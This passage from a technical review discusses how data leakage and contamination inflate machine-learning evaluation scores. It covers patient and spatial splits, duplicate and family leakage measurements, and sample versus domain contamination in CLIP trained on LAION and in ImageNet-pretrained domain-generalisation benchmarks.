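Saeb and colleagues replied that a model meant to diagnose new patients should unquestionably be tested on data split by patient. They wrote that in a small study split by record, one could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They added that a random split of records is also wrong for predicting a known patient's future, because it trains the model on records from after the prediction.

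Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, expressed the choice mathematically. Let Z be the person's identity. If the model will be used on new people, the test should estimate the expected error averaged over Z, and all of a person's records must be on one side of the split. If the model will make a prognosis from a known person's past, the test should estimate the expected error given Z, and that person's records belong on both sides. Varoquaux agreed with Little that changing the split can only measure a confound, not remove it. But he thought the intended use should dictate the split in clinical applications.

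Little's mathematics is sound, but his model assumes that future records come from the same people as the training records. A study that drew each record from the whole population would hardly ever draw the same person twice, whereas the people in the smartphone study contributed 343 records each on average. The mismatch he objects to arises with every new patient. His point about underfitting is stronger. When Saeb and colleagues split two people into two folds, each model trained on only one person, so the 27% error is a poor guide to how a model trained on thirty would perform. Underfitting is a much weaker explanation for the remaining gap between 7% and 2%, since those models trained on 29 of the 30 people.

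### Testing a map near the training data or far from it

Ecologists have had a similar dispute about maps, where the related examples are neighbouring places. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) predicted the above-ground biomass of central African forests. They combined inventories of 11.8 million trees from logging concessions in five countries into one-kilometre squares. A random forest then predicted each square's biomass from satellite images, climate, terrain and soil.

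With ten random folds, the predictions accounted for about half the variation in biomass (R² = 0.53). Ploton and colleagues then divided the squares into 44 geographical clusters and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14, and the typical error was 26% of average biomass, hardly better than the 27.7% from predicting the average everywhere.

In a third test, they removed all training squares within a given distance of each test square and gradually increased that distance. R² was 0.50 with no exclusion zone, about 0.15 at 50 kilometres and practically zero beyond 100. To prevent unfamiliar conditions from causing the drop, they kept only test squares whose climate, terrain and satellite readings fell within the range of the remaining training data.

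A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the original model at every distance. The original predictors were also enough to locate a square to within about 25 kilometres. The original model had apparently used them to infer a square's location and then relied on the biomass of neighbouring squares, which is a familiarity-based shortcut.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that this is the wrong test for a map. They define a map's accuracy as an average over all its squares, including those next to a training square. The best way to estimate it is to measure test squares drawn at random from the whole map. Some of these will be close to training data, as will some of the squares people look up, and the estimate is unbiased without any minimum distance between test and training squares.

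They tested the argument on a 928 by 1,642 kilometre region of the Amazon, treating an existing biomass map as the truth. They drew 500 training squares, trained a random forest on them, estimated its error in several ways and compared each estimate with the actual error over the whole map. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of placing the training squares. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the squares were spread over the region, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. Both of Ploton's spatial methods overestimated the error in every case.

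The distances involved explain much of this result. With 500 randomly placed squares in a region of that size, a location is on average only about 28 kilometres from the nearest square. Wadoux and colleagues used an exclusion radius of 350 kilometres, just over the distance at which biomass values stopped being correlated. A circle of that radius covers a quarter of the region. The spatial test therefore measured the accuracy of predictions far from any data, which would hardly ever be needed for the finished map.

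The Amazon result doesn't support the R² of 0.53 for central Africa. Ploton's data came from dense clusters separated by large unsampled areas, and Wadoux and colleagues themselves found random cross-validation too optimistic for clustered data. They returned to that problem in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022). The figure of 0.14 doesn't measure the whole map's accuracy either, because it leaves out the advantage of squares with training data nearby.

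Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, reproduced the Amazon simulation and added a moderately clustered sample and a map of an entirely new region. They compared the distance from each map location to the nearest training point with the distance from each test point to the nearest training point in the same cross-validation round. Under random cross-validation, the test distances were too short to match the map distances unless the training points were spread at random. When they held out spatial blocks, the test distances were too long unless the map covered a new region.

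They recommend methods that choose the folds so that the two sets of distances match as closely as possible. These methods apply the principle of matching p_test to p_use when the relation is a matter of degree. The researcher must know which locations the map will cover. Distance is also only a stand-in for similarity, and a new region may differ in ways that the available predictors don't capture. Reporting accuracy at each distance would avoid committing to a single use.

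Mapping an entirely new region is the ecological counterpart of domain generalisation, and for that task, holding out whole blocks gave suitable distances between training and test data.

### Naming the familiar population

Under the use-based view, related data may appear on both sides of a split only if the published claim is explicitly limited to the population in the training data. GesturePebbleZ1 can support the claim that a model recognises further gestures by the same four people, but not the claim simply that it recognises gestures, because readers will take that to include gestures by strangers.

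The use-based view therefore doesn't excuse leakage when the claim is about unseen domains. A researcher who reports that a model generalises to new hospitals is claiming that it will work on patients from sources outside the training data. For that use, p_use is close to zero, so the use-based view requires nearly the same separation as the strict one. If a study trains on the Nickparvar collection of brain scans and presents SARTAJ as external validation, the fact that some models are used on familiar patients would not justify overlap, because "external" excludes those patients.

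Even where familiar cases are legitimate, p_use has to be forecast. A hospital may know what share of its patients return, but another hospital that adopts the model will have a different share, and the share can fall as the training data age. Researchers can also choose the intended use after seeing the scores, and can often find one that fits the higher score. Fixing the intended use before running the test prevents this.

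A shared benchmark poses a further difficulty because its many users need different things. In the previous section's example, one method did better whenever p was above 0.4 and the other whenever it was below. If a benchmark doesn't specify a use, it doesn't determine which method is better.

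## The view that related data change scores little, and the measurements

The strict and use-based views differ on which related data a researcher has to keep out of training. A third view is that the choice often makes little practical difference, because the score is about the same with or without those data.

It is plausible that related data change the score little, because inflation is the leakage rate p times the gain a_r − b, and the product of two modest fractions is small. If a tenth of the test examples have a relative in training and gain ten points from it, the overall score rises by one point. A researcher might accept an error of that size to avoid discarding data or tracing everyone's family. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, note that checks for overlap between training data and benchmarks have come mostly from the developers of image models,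 who have often concluded that the effect was minimal.

### Families and repeated scans in brain imaging

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of real twins in fMRI scans of people at rest, in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*. They used four datasets of children and young adults, with between about 400 and 8,000 participants each. For each person, they calculated the correlation in activity between every pair of 268 brain regions. They then predicted age, attention problems and performance on a reasoning test from the 5% of these connections most closely related to the trait. The model was ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients.

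Each model's score was r, the correlation between predicted and actual values, in five-fold cross-validation repeated 100 times. In the smallest dataset, with each family kept in one fold, r was 0.80 for age, 0.30 for reasoning and 0.01 for attention problems, the last of which is close to chance.

Two of the datasets record which participants are related. When Rosenblatt and colleagues ignored this and let relatives fall into different folds, r changed by only 0.00 to 0.02. But only about a quarter of participants had a relative in the study. With five random folds, a person's sibling is in the training set about 80% of the time, so leakage affected roughly 20% of participants.

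They then restricted the largest dataset to 563 pairs of twins, which brought the leakage rate to about 80%. Leakage raised r by 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other two traits. The increase for age is surprisingly small, because twins are the same age and a model that matched someone to their twin would have predicted their age correctly. Across a wider set of traits, the twins' similarity on a trait also did not strongly predict how much leakage raised the score.

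Exact copies had a much larger effect. Rosenblatt and colleagues duplicated the scans of randomly chosen participants, equal to 20% of the dataset, and treated the copies as new people. This raised r by between 0.04 and 0.29, depending on the dataset and trait. In the smallest dataset, r rose by 0.04 for age, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.28 for attention problems, so the useless model for attention problems appeared to have some predictive power.

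The leakage rate doesn't explain why copies mattered so much more than relatives. In a dataset of 1,000 people with 200 repeats, 400 of the 1,200 records have a copy, and about 80% of those have their copy in the training set when they are tested. The leakage rate is therefore about 27%, slightly above the 20% for families and far below the 80% for twins. The result for copies shows that this linear model can memorise individuals. The model probably gained so little from twins because their brain connections are too different for a pattern memorised from one to fit the other. A real follow-up scan of the same person would presumably have an effect between those of a twin's scan and an exact copy.

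The same paper's results on model coefficients also count against treating family leakage as harmless. Researchers use these coefficients to judge which brain connections matter for a trait. When relatives appeared in both training and test sets, the coefficients had a median correlation of 0.79 to 0.94 with those of models without leakage. For repeated participants the range was hardly lower, at 0.74 to 0.93, although the repeats changed the scores far more. Some of the difference may come from dividing people into folds differently, but two models with the same r can still lead to different conclusions about the brain.

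The effect of family leakage varied widely in small samples. For reasoning in the largest dataset, it changed r by between −0.34 and +0.25 in samples of 100 people, and by between −0.12 and +0.13 in samples of 400. Taking the median over ten divisions into folds narrowed the range at 400 people to between −0.02 and +0.04, so most of the variation was due to chance rather than consistent inflation. A researcher who has 100 patients and splits them only once could still see a large change in r.

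Rosenblatt and colleagues find the small family effects reassuring for existing studies of this kind, but they take the strict view that ignoring family structure is leakage whatever the goal. They also expect neural networks, which most research on domain generalisation uses, to be more susceptible to leakage than the simple models they tested.

### Near-copies of malware

*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026), an audit of image benchmarks, supports that expectation, at least for near-copies. The benchmarks test recognition of malware families, which are groups of malicious programs derived from the same code. Researchers turn each program into an image by treating its bytes as shades of grey or colour, and variants of one program often produce nearly identical images.

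Larson and Leach trained networks on seven benchmarks, first with a random split and then after reducing each group of near-duplicates to a single image. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell by 5.3 percentage points on Virus-MNIST, 6.1 on MaleVis, 8.4 on MalNet-Tiny and 10.5 on MOTIF, which all contain many near-duplicates. It also fell by 3.7 points on AndroDex, but the drop on that benchmark was statistically clear for only one of the three networks they tried. The drops of 1.3 points on Dumpware10 and 0.5 on Malimg were within the margin of error.

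Larson and Leach attribute the last two results to little or no leakage. This explanation fits Dumpware10, where 14.6% of the test images have a near-duplicate in training, better than Malimg, where about 33% do. Malimg's score more likely had almost no room to rise, since the network was 99.1% accurate even without near-duplicates. If b is 99.1%, leakage can raise accuracy on the leaked images by at most 0.9 points, and since these are a third of the test set, it can raise the overall score by at most 0.3 points.

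Removing near-duplicates also shrinks the training set, by 58% for MaleVis, which could lower accuracy by itself. To check this, Larson and Leach kept the deduplicated test set fixed and removed everything related to it from the remaining images. They then compared training on one image per group with training on all the remaining images, duplicates included. The full set was 1.2 to 2.3 times as large, but on each of the five benchmarks where deduplication had lowered accuracy, the two sets gave results within 1.3 points of each other. With the two kinds of training set made equal in size, the one with duplicates was never significantly better, and on MaleVis it was 4.7 points worse. Extra copies of training images therefore barely helped unless they were also copies of test images, and the smaller training set can't explain the drops.

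Another possible explanation is that leaked images come from easier malware families. To test this, Larson and Leach compared a single trained network's accuracy on leaked and unleaked test images, adjusting for the mix of families. On the published splits, accuracy was 22.0 points higher for leaked images on MalNet-Tiny and 15.8 points higher on MaleVis. Multiplying these gaps by the leakage rates, 36.2% and 50.6%, gives an expected inflation of about 8 points for each benchmark. The drops of 8.4 and 6.1 points on the random splits are consistent with this, given their margins of error.

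### How tumour scores held despite near-twins

The brain-tumour study by Vangala and colleagues appears to be the best evidence for the third view. In the Nickparvar collection, 460 of the 1,600 official test images (28.8%) have a near-twin in the training set, usually the same scan after resizing or re-encoding. Vangala and colleagues trained nine kinds of network to distinguish three types of tumour and healthy brains, and scored them with and without those 460 images. Removing the images raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) by a mean of 0.009 across the networks. The best network scored 0.950 both times, and the weakest improved from 0.589 to 0.622.

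They suggest three possible reasons. The leaked images may be at least as hard as the others, twelve rounds of training on randomly altered images may have been too few for the networks to memorise individual scans, or the task may be so easy that memorising scans adds nothing.

The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it changed only the test set. Dropping the leaked images from the test compares a_r with a_u, the accuracy on the other images, whereas inflation depends on b, the accuracy on the same leaked images after their near-twins are removed from training. Suppose a network is right on 95% of both the leaked images and the others, but would be right on only 85% of the leaked ones without their near-twins in training. Removing the leaked images from the test would leave the score at 95%, although the near-twins had inflated the score on the full test by 0.288 × 10,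 or 2.9 points.

Vangala and colleagues tested whether the leaked images were harder by using two general image models that had not been trained on these collections. On the simpler task of separating tumours from healthy brains, one model was 3.5 points more accurate on the leaked images and the other 10.1 points less, so the question remains open.

Nearly all the test images with a traceable patient have another slice from that patient in training, and removing near-twins leaves most of these slices in place. If neighbouring slices help a network nearly as much as near-twins do, accuracy on the remaining "clean" images is also inflated, and comparing them with the leaked images will show little difference. On 559 images from the SARTAJ collection not in Nickparvar, accuracy was only 0.03 lower on average, which suggests the total inflation may be modest. But SARTAJ has known labelling errors,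 and some of its scans come from the same original source as Nickparvar's.

### When a copy has the wrong label

*E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), another large dataset, provides stronger evidence that near-duplicates can be harmless and shows why. It contains photographs of data-centre hardware, such as hard drives and memory modules. A model labelled the training images, and people labelled nearly 10,000 test images. The researchers first kept all near-duplicates of test images out of training, then put them back, which raised the leakage rate from 0 to 37%. Unlike Vangala and colleagues, they retrained the network and kept the test set fixed, so the change in score measures inflation directly.

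Near-duplicates in the training set raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Even on the 3,588 test images that had a near-duplicate in training, the change was within the margin of error. But when Lobandi and colleagues scored the same networks against labels that a model had assigned to the test images, the near-duplicates raised accuracy by 3.0 points.

The difference arises because near-duplicates mostly have the same model-made label, whether or not it is correct. A network that repeats a memorised wrong label is marked correct if the test label contains the same mistake, but a human label often differs. One can estimate from the paper's agreement rates that a network that reproduced the model-made label of every test image would match the human labels about 66% of the time. The network trained without near-duplicates already reached 64.3%, so memorisation could add very little. With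 accurate training labels, the same near-duplicates could have inflated the score considerably.

Ramos and colleagues found that leakage can even lower a score when the labels conflict. They examined ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where 789 of the 50,000 validation images also appear in the training set, all but 11 with a different label. The network got only 30% of the 789 images right, so removing them raised its overall accuracy from 80.4% to 81.2%. Among validation images with a nearly identical training copy, it got 96% right when the two labels matched and 31% when they differed. Images with conflicting labels may already be ambiguous, which would explain part of that gap.

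They also tested OpenCLIP, a model trained to match 400 million web images with their captions, on the same ImageNet photographs. It was right on 67.7% of the 2,281 photographs with a nearly identical image in its training data and on 53.5% of the rest. Because only 4.6% of the photographs were leaked, including them raised the overall score by just 0.64 points. Here too, the leaked photographs may simply be easier, so the experiments that retrained CLIP (the model OpenCLIP reproduces) without such images are more informative.

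### What governs the size of the inflation

The table compares cases where researchers kept the related data apart and retrained the model. The leakage rates for brain scans are estimates based on the numbers of relatives and copies.

| Related data | Source | Leakage rate | Score without leakage | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family members, reasoning | Rosenblatt and colleagues | about 20% | r = 0.30 | 0.00 |
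| Copied brain scans, reasoning | Rosenblatt and colleagues | about 27% | r = 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Copied brain scans, attention problems | Rosenblatt and colleagues | about 27% | r = 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Near-duplicates in MalNet-Tiny | Larson and Leach | about 36% | 70.3% | 8.4 points |
| Near-duplicates in Malimg | Larson and Leach | about 33% | 99.1% | 0.5 points, within error |
| Near-duplicates of hardware photos, human test labels | Lobandi and colleagues | 37% | 64.3% | under 0.1 points |

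The leakage rate alone is a poor guide to score inflation, which ranged from almost nothing to 8.4 points at leakage rates of 33% to 37%. The rate does matter when everything else stays the same. Rosenblatt and colleagues found in a simulation that the effect of family leakage grew with the share of participants who had relatives in the dataset.

Closeness matters more, meaning how similar two examples are in the form the model receives. Two programs can be near-duplicates for one model but not for another. MOTIF's creators had already removed duplicate programs. When Larson and Leach represented the remaining programs by measured features of the code, only 2.2% had a near-duplicate, and separating the near-duplicates did not lower accuracy. When they turned the same programs into images, 19.7% had a near-duplicate, and separating them lowered accuracy by 10.5 points.

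The accuracy without leakage limits inflation, which can't exceed p × (1 − b) because a_r can't exceed 1. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) copied 20% of the test rows, with their labels, into the training sets of eight tabular datasets. AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, rose by 1.5 points on average. It rose by 4.8 and 3.6 points on the two hardest datasets, where the AUC without leakage was 0.74 and 0.70. A low starting score leaves room for inflation but doesn't guarantee it, as the hardware photographs show.

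Evidence on sample size is harder to interpret. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran leakage experiments on 2,047 tabular datasets. In one, he duplicated examples of the rarer class before splitting the data, as researchers sometimes do to balance the classes. The inflation in AUC fell from 0.247 with 50 examples to 0.069 with 2,000 from the same datasets, because a model with more genuine data depends less on the copies. Yet when Roth compared different datasets across seven kinds of leakage, size explained almost none of the variation in inflation. That analysis fitted a single trend to all seven kinds, including one that had no effect at any size, so it may understate how much size matters for duplicates. The result is still a reason not to assume that a large dataset prevents inflation.

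The effect also depends on the learning method. In Sharma's experiment, the copies added 2.6 points for random forests but only 0.7 for logistic regression. Roth found the smallest effects in a simple probabilistic model and logistic regression, and the largest in unrestricted decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods. The gap between decision trees and logistic regression grew from 0.011 AUC when he duplicated 5% of the data to 0.064 when he duplicated 30%.

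A model's size is a poor indicator of how much leakage inflates its score. In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) trained models to find passwords and other secrets in source code, using a benchmark in which 59% of the samples they selected had an exact copy. They scored the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. A random forest's score fell from 0.89 to 0.77 after they removed exact copies, and to 0.65 when they tested only on samples with no exact or near-duplicates. The score of GraphCodeBERT, a much larger pretrained network, fell from 0.97 to 0.92 and then to 0.90 under the same two changes.

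Removing the exact copies also cut the dataset by more than half, and samples without duplicates may be harder, so these drops do not measure inflation alone. The difference between the models is still informative, because the same changes applied to both. It is also consistent with the malware results, where a nearest-neighbour method lost 17 to 34 points on the five affected benchmarks, far more than the image networks. Leakage seems to inflate scores most for methods that rely heavily on the closest training example.

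### Why an unchanged score is weak evidence

To detect generalisation, a test has to give a low score to a model that doesn't generalise. Getting the same score after removing related data doesn't show that the test does this, because the model may be using another shortcut that works equally well on the remaining test data.

In the tumour images, for example, Nickparvar's healthy scans come from a different source than its tumour scans. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple model only on properties of the image files, such as their dimensions, size and compression settings. It separated tumours from healthy brains with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, compared with 0.967 for ResNet-50 and 0.989 for the best network. The networks aren't given the file properties, but they can pick up traces of the source in the pixels, such as brightness or the effects of resizing. Removing near-twins does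 not remove these traces. A network that had learned only to recognise the source could therefore score about as well as ResNet-50 both before and after the near-twins were removed. Only a direct test of what a network relies on would show whether it had done this.

A test can also be uninformative because it is very easy. On Malimg, a method that uses only 32-by-32-pixel thumbnails is 98.4% accurate with a random split, so a stable 99% there does almost nothing to distinguish a network that generalises well from one that doesn't.

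Nearly all of these measurements also come from ordinary splits within one dataset, without a held-out domain. A model usually does worse on a new domain, which leaves more room for related data to raise its score. When Larson and Leach trained on older MOTIF programs and tested on later ones, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 45.4% for random splits with the same number of programs from each family. The later programs had fewer near-duplicates in training, which explains part of the gap. But copies of those later programs in the training set could have added up to 79 points on the affected images, compared with 55 at the accuracy of the random split. However, related data from different domains may be less alike than related data within one domain, which would reduce the effect. The 0.02 for families in brain imaging therefore does not estimate how much related data would inflate scores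 in a leave-one-domain-out test.

The measurements support a modest version of this view. Distantly related examples often change scores very little, and a published result isn't worthless just because a few of them are split between the training and test sets. The measurements give less support to ignoring related examples when planning a new test. To know that the inflation is small, a researcher has to identify those examples and retrain the model without them, which also gives a leak-free score to report instead.

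## Removing near-copies or removing the whole domain from large training sets

Unlike most small datasets, a training set of hundreds of millions of web images may contain both copies of the test images and many other images from the domain that the test treats as unseen. Researchers must then decide how much to remove before calling that domain unseen.

Sample contamination means copies or near-copies of test examples in the training data. Domain contamination means training data from the supposedly unseen domain, even if none of it copies a test example. If the held-out domain is a hospital, a re-encoded copy of a test scan is sample contamination, and scans of the hospital's other patients are domain contamination. An ordinary leave-one-domain-out test prevents domain contamination by leaving out the hospital's whole dataset. Web images aren't sorted by domain, so there is no separate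 dataset for the held-out domain to leave out.

Two experiments on the image model CLIP removed different amounts of training data, and their results seem to contradict each other. All five researchers behind the first also worked on the second.

### CLIP and LAION

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding and one that does the same for text. Training on captioned images brings each image's embedding close to its caption's. To classify a new image, a researcher writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the phrase whose embedding is most similar to the image's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

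Researchers use LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, to train their own versions of CLIP. These models do well on tests that are hard for models trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. ImageNet-Sketch, for example, contains 50,889 drawings of the objects in ImageNet, and ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Both are new domains for a model trained on ImageNet, but LAION may already contain similar images.

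### Removing the images closest to the test

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether close lookalikes in LAION explain these high scores. They measured the similarity s of two images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings in an existing CLIP model. For a test image t_i and a training set D, the nearest-neighbour similarity is

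s_i(D) = max s(t_i, x) over all images x in D.

Similarity to the nearest training image predicted CLIP's accuracy on sketches well. Accuracy was about 35% at a similarity of 0.38 and up to 69% when the training data contained a duplicate. But the sketches with lookalikes may simply be easier to classify, as may the leaked ImageNet photographs in the previous section.

To measure the effect directly, they retrained CLIP without the lookalikes. They used ImageNet to decide how much similarity to allow. The set of nearest-neighbour similarities for all the test images is what they call a training set's similarity gap, and they pruned LAION until its gap matched ImageNet's:

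1. They removed near-duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million images and hardly affected accuracy, and added ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test image, they found its similarity to the closest ImageNet image.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images.

Suppose the closest ImageNet image to a test drawing of a violin has a similarity of 0.60 to it. The procedure deletes a LAION drawing whose similarity to the test drawing is 0.65, but keeps one at 0.58 unless it is too close to another test image.

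For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.21% to 44.78%. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Only 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, so new errors on those images could account for at most about three points of the 5.4-point drop. The rest probably came from losing training images that were similar but not copies.

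The pruned CLIP model's 44.78% accuracy on the sketches is very high for a model whose closest training images are no closer to the test images than ImageNet's. Among models trained on ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary photographs predicts accuracy on sketches fairly well. The pruned CLIP model scored 68.34% on ImageNet's validation photographs, and an ImageNet-trained model with that score would be expected to score roughly 14% on the sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity between training and test images is not the main reason for CLIP's performance, and that the scale and diversity of its data help it learn more general features.

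However, the pruning matched only the single closest image. The paper's appendix also gives the number of images just below the cutoff, with more than 90% of the permitted similarity. For ImageNet-Sketch, pruned LAION still had 8.9 million of these, nearly seventy times as many as ImageNet's 131,000.

They also said they had not removed the whole domain. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of other animals. They did not try to remove all sketches because they saw no fair way to define the domain. For instance, it was unclear whether the domain should include tattoos or a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

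### Removing the whole style

In the second experiment, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) classified images by texture. It counted an image as natural if it kept the fine texture of real objects, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most drawings and cartoons. It put mixed cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, in a third class, ambiguous.

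One researcher labelled 19,000 LAION images by these rules. Two others relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label for 93% of them. The team then trained classifiers to sort the rest of LAION. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images classified as natural really were natural, and did the same for renditions. These strict thresholds left almost two thirds of LAION classified as ambiguous.

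They first applied the classifiers to a training set that the earlier experiment had pruned against six tests at once. At least 6.4% of its images, or more than 11 million, were still renditions. With less cautious thresholds, the estimate was 11.8%. The cautious estimate before pruning was 7.9%, so pruning had left most of the domain in the training set.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images and compared it with a model trained on an equally large random sample of LAION. They also cleaned the tests, since some mixed natural images with renditions. In ImageNet-R, for example, the classifiers identified nearly 10% of the images as natural at their ordinary thresholds. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

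| Training data, 57 million images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was less than half as high, although accuracy on natural images was slightly higher. Comparing the random sample with the natural set doesn't isolate the effect of renditions, because the random sample also differs in other ways, such as containing many ambiguous images. In the third row, replacing 13 million natural images with renditions recovered all the lost accuracy without adding any ambiguous images.

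Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't control which objects appeared in each training set. If drawings on the web show different objects from photographs, some of the gain could have come from the objects instead of the style. That is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 20 points, since the models were about equally good at recognising objects in photographs.

The natural-only model generalised to some extent. It scored 17.81%, whereas guessing would score no more than 0.5% because each of the seven rendition tests has at least 200 classes. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But more photographs didn't close the gap, since at every size from 4 to 57 million images, the natural-only model had only about 40% of the comparison model's accuracy on most rendition tests.

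### Why both results stand

The first experiment deleted the training images that most resembled each test image, but it left more than 11 million other renditions in the training set. A network can learn how outlines relate to objects from drawings of cats, cars and chairs, then apply this to a drawing of a dog even without a close match in the training set. The second experiment removed those other drawings as well.

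The first result therefore supports the claim that CLIP recognises new drawings without relying mainly on near-copies, but not the claim that it would recognise drawings well if it had never trained on any. The second result shows that it would do poorly, so a high score on ImageNet-Sketch is not evidence of domain generalisation when the model has trained on drawings. The second paper presents its findings as a direct challenge to the first. They do undermine the explanation that scale and diversity produced general features, but they do not cast doubt on the measured drop of 5.4 points.

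Scores from the two experiments are not directly comparable because the first used about 200 million images and reported each test separately, while the second used 57 million and averaged over seven tests. Both were controlled experiments on fairly small CLIP models. They explain where such a model's accuracy comes from, but provide little evidence of how well current systems recognise drawings.

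On the strict view, the second experiment suggests that keeping related examples apart may not be enough, because two drawings can be related simply by being drawings. On the use-based view, the amount to remove depends on the claim. A company whose app labels its users' sketches has no reason to test a model that has never trained on sketches, so it should remove only the copies of its test images from the training set. If it claims that the model will handle visual styles it wasn't trained on, it has to remove a whole style.

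Traces of a test domain in the training data don't all raise the score by the same amount. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on mixtures with controlled domains and classes. A diverse set of training domains was essential for generalising to an unseen one. But when the training data included only some classes from the test domain, the model could do surprisingly badly on that domain's other classes. If the included classes were poorly chosen, it could generalise even less well than when the domain was entirely absent. Finding some drawings in the training data therefore shows domain contamination, but the researcher must still retrain the model to measure how much the contamination inflated the score.

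### Making a model forget a domain

Retraining CLIP for every test domain takes a lot of compute. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried a substitute that needs less, called unlearning, in which further training makes an existing model forget a domain. They used DomainNet, a benchmark with six domains ranging from photographs to rough doodles. They trained CLIP so that a classifier could not distinguish CLIP's internal values for DomainNet images from those for random noise, while also training it on 595,000 other captioned images to preserve its general abilities.

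Compared with a model that received only the second kind of training, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.0% on clip art, from 57.2% to 45.5% on sketches, and from 8.2% to 0.3% on doodles. But it fell from 80.7% to 73.3% on DomainNet's photographs too, and from 49.7% to 45.5% on average over 33 other datasets, so some of the loss on sketches may be due to general damage to the model.

Unlearning also produces a different model from one that never trained on the domain. The unlearned model was trained to treat sketches as noise, whereas a CLIP model trained only on photographs would not necessarily do so. The unlearned model's score could therefore be too low, or too high if the forgetting was incomplete. The method is useful for checking whether a fine-tuning technique depends on what CLIP learned in pretraining, but it can't replace the retraining experiments as a measure of domain contamination.

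### ImageNet pretraining in the standard benchmarks

Domain contamination was a problem in this field before web-scale data, because researchers have usually started from a network trained to classify ImageNet images and fine-tuned it on the source domains. If the held-out domain consists of photographs, the network has already learned from over a million labelled images of the same general kind.

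Yu and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing two ways of using a pretrained network. Linear probing trains only the last layer, while full fine-tuning updates the whole network. If training on the source domains helps much with the held-out domain, full fine-tuning should do better there than linear probing.

On OfficeHome, which shows household and office objects in four styles, linear probing averaged 67.9% and full fine-tuning 65.5%. On PACS, which has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, the two were about equal when photographs were held out (97.7% and 97.4%), but when sketches were held out, linear probing scored 45.9% and full fine-tuning 77.1%. Linear probing generally did better relative to full fine-tuning the more closely a domain resembled ImageNet. On the domains most like ImageNet, much of the score seems to come from pretraining rather than from the source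 domains that the method is supposed to learn from.

Yu and colleagues interpret this as leakage, but they also mention another possible explanation. Fine-tuning can distort good general features, which would favour linear probing even if the pretraining data contained nothing from the test domain. The link with resemblance to ImageNet makes leakage more plausible but doesn't rule out distortion.

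They recommend training from scratch where the dataset is large enough, or else starting from a network pretrained without labels (self-supervised pretraining). They also recommend testing each trained model on several held-out domains. With one self-supervised network, full fine-tuning scored 57.3% on OfficeHome and linear probing scored 43.4%, and they take this reversal as a sign of less leakage. It could also mean that features learned without labels are harder for a single layer to use. With another self-supervised network, linear probing scored just 7.5%, which looks more like a result of unsuitable features than of an absence of leakage. Self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet also removes only the labels and keeps the photographs, so the domain remains in the training data.

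The choice of pretraining affected how the methods ranked. Yu and colleagues ranked ten methods under the old protocol and under two versions of the new one. RSC rose from seventh to second in both new rankings. Fishr dropped from third to eighth in one and sixth in the other. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over training, was first in all three rankings.

Many of these changes in rank reflect tiny differences. In one of the new rankings, the methods in second to seventh place all scored between 71.6% and 72.0%. A better argument for the new protocol is that its rankings agreed more closely with those from training from scratch. The rank correlation was 0.58 or 0.60 for self-supervised pretraining and 0.26 for ordinary ImageNet pretraining, though correlations based on ten methods are imprecise.

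### Splitting the test by what the pretrained model already knows

Most recent methods start from CLIP instead of an ImageNet network, so training from scratch is rarely practical. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) divided the test data and left the pretraining data unchanged. They first checked whether an image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION predicted accuracy after fine-tuning, and found only a weak relationship.

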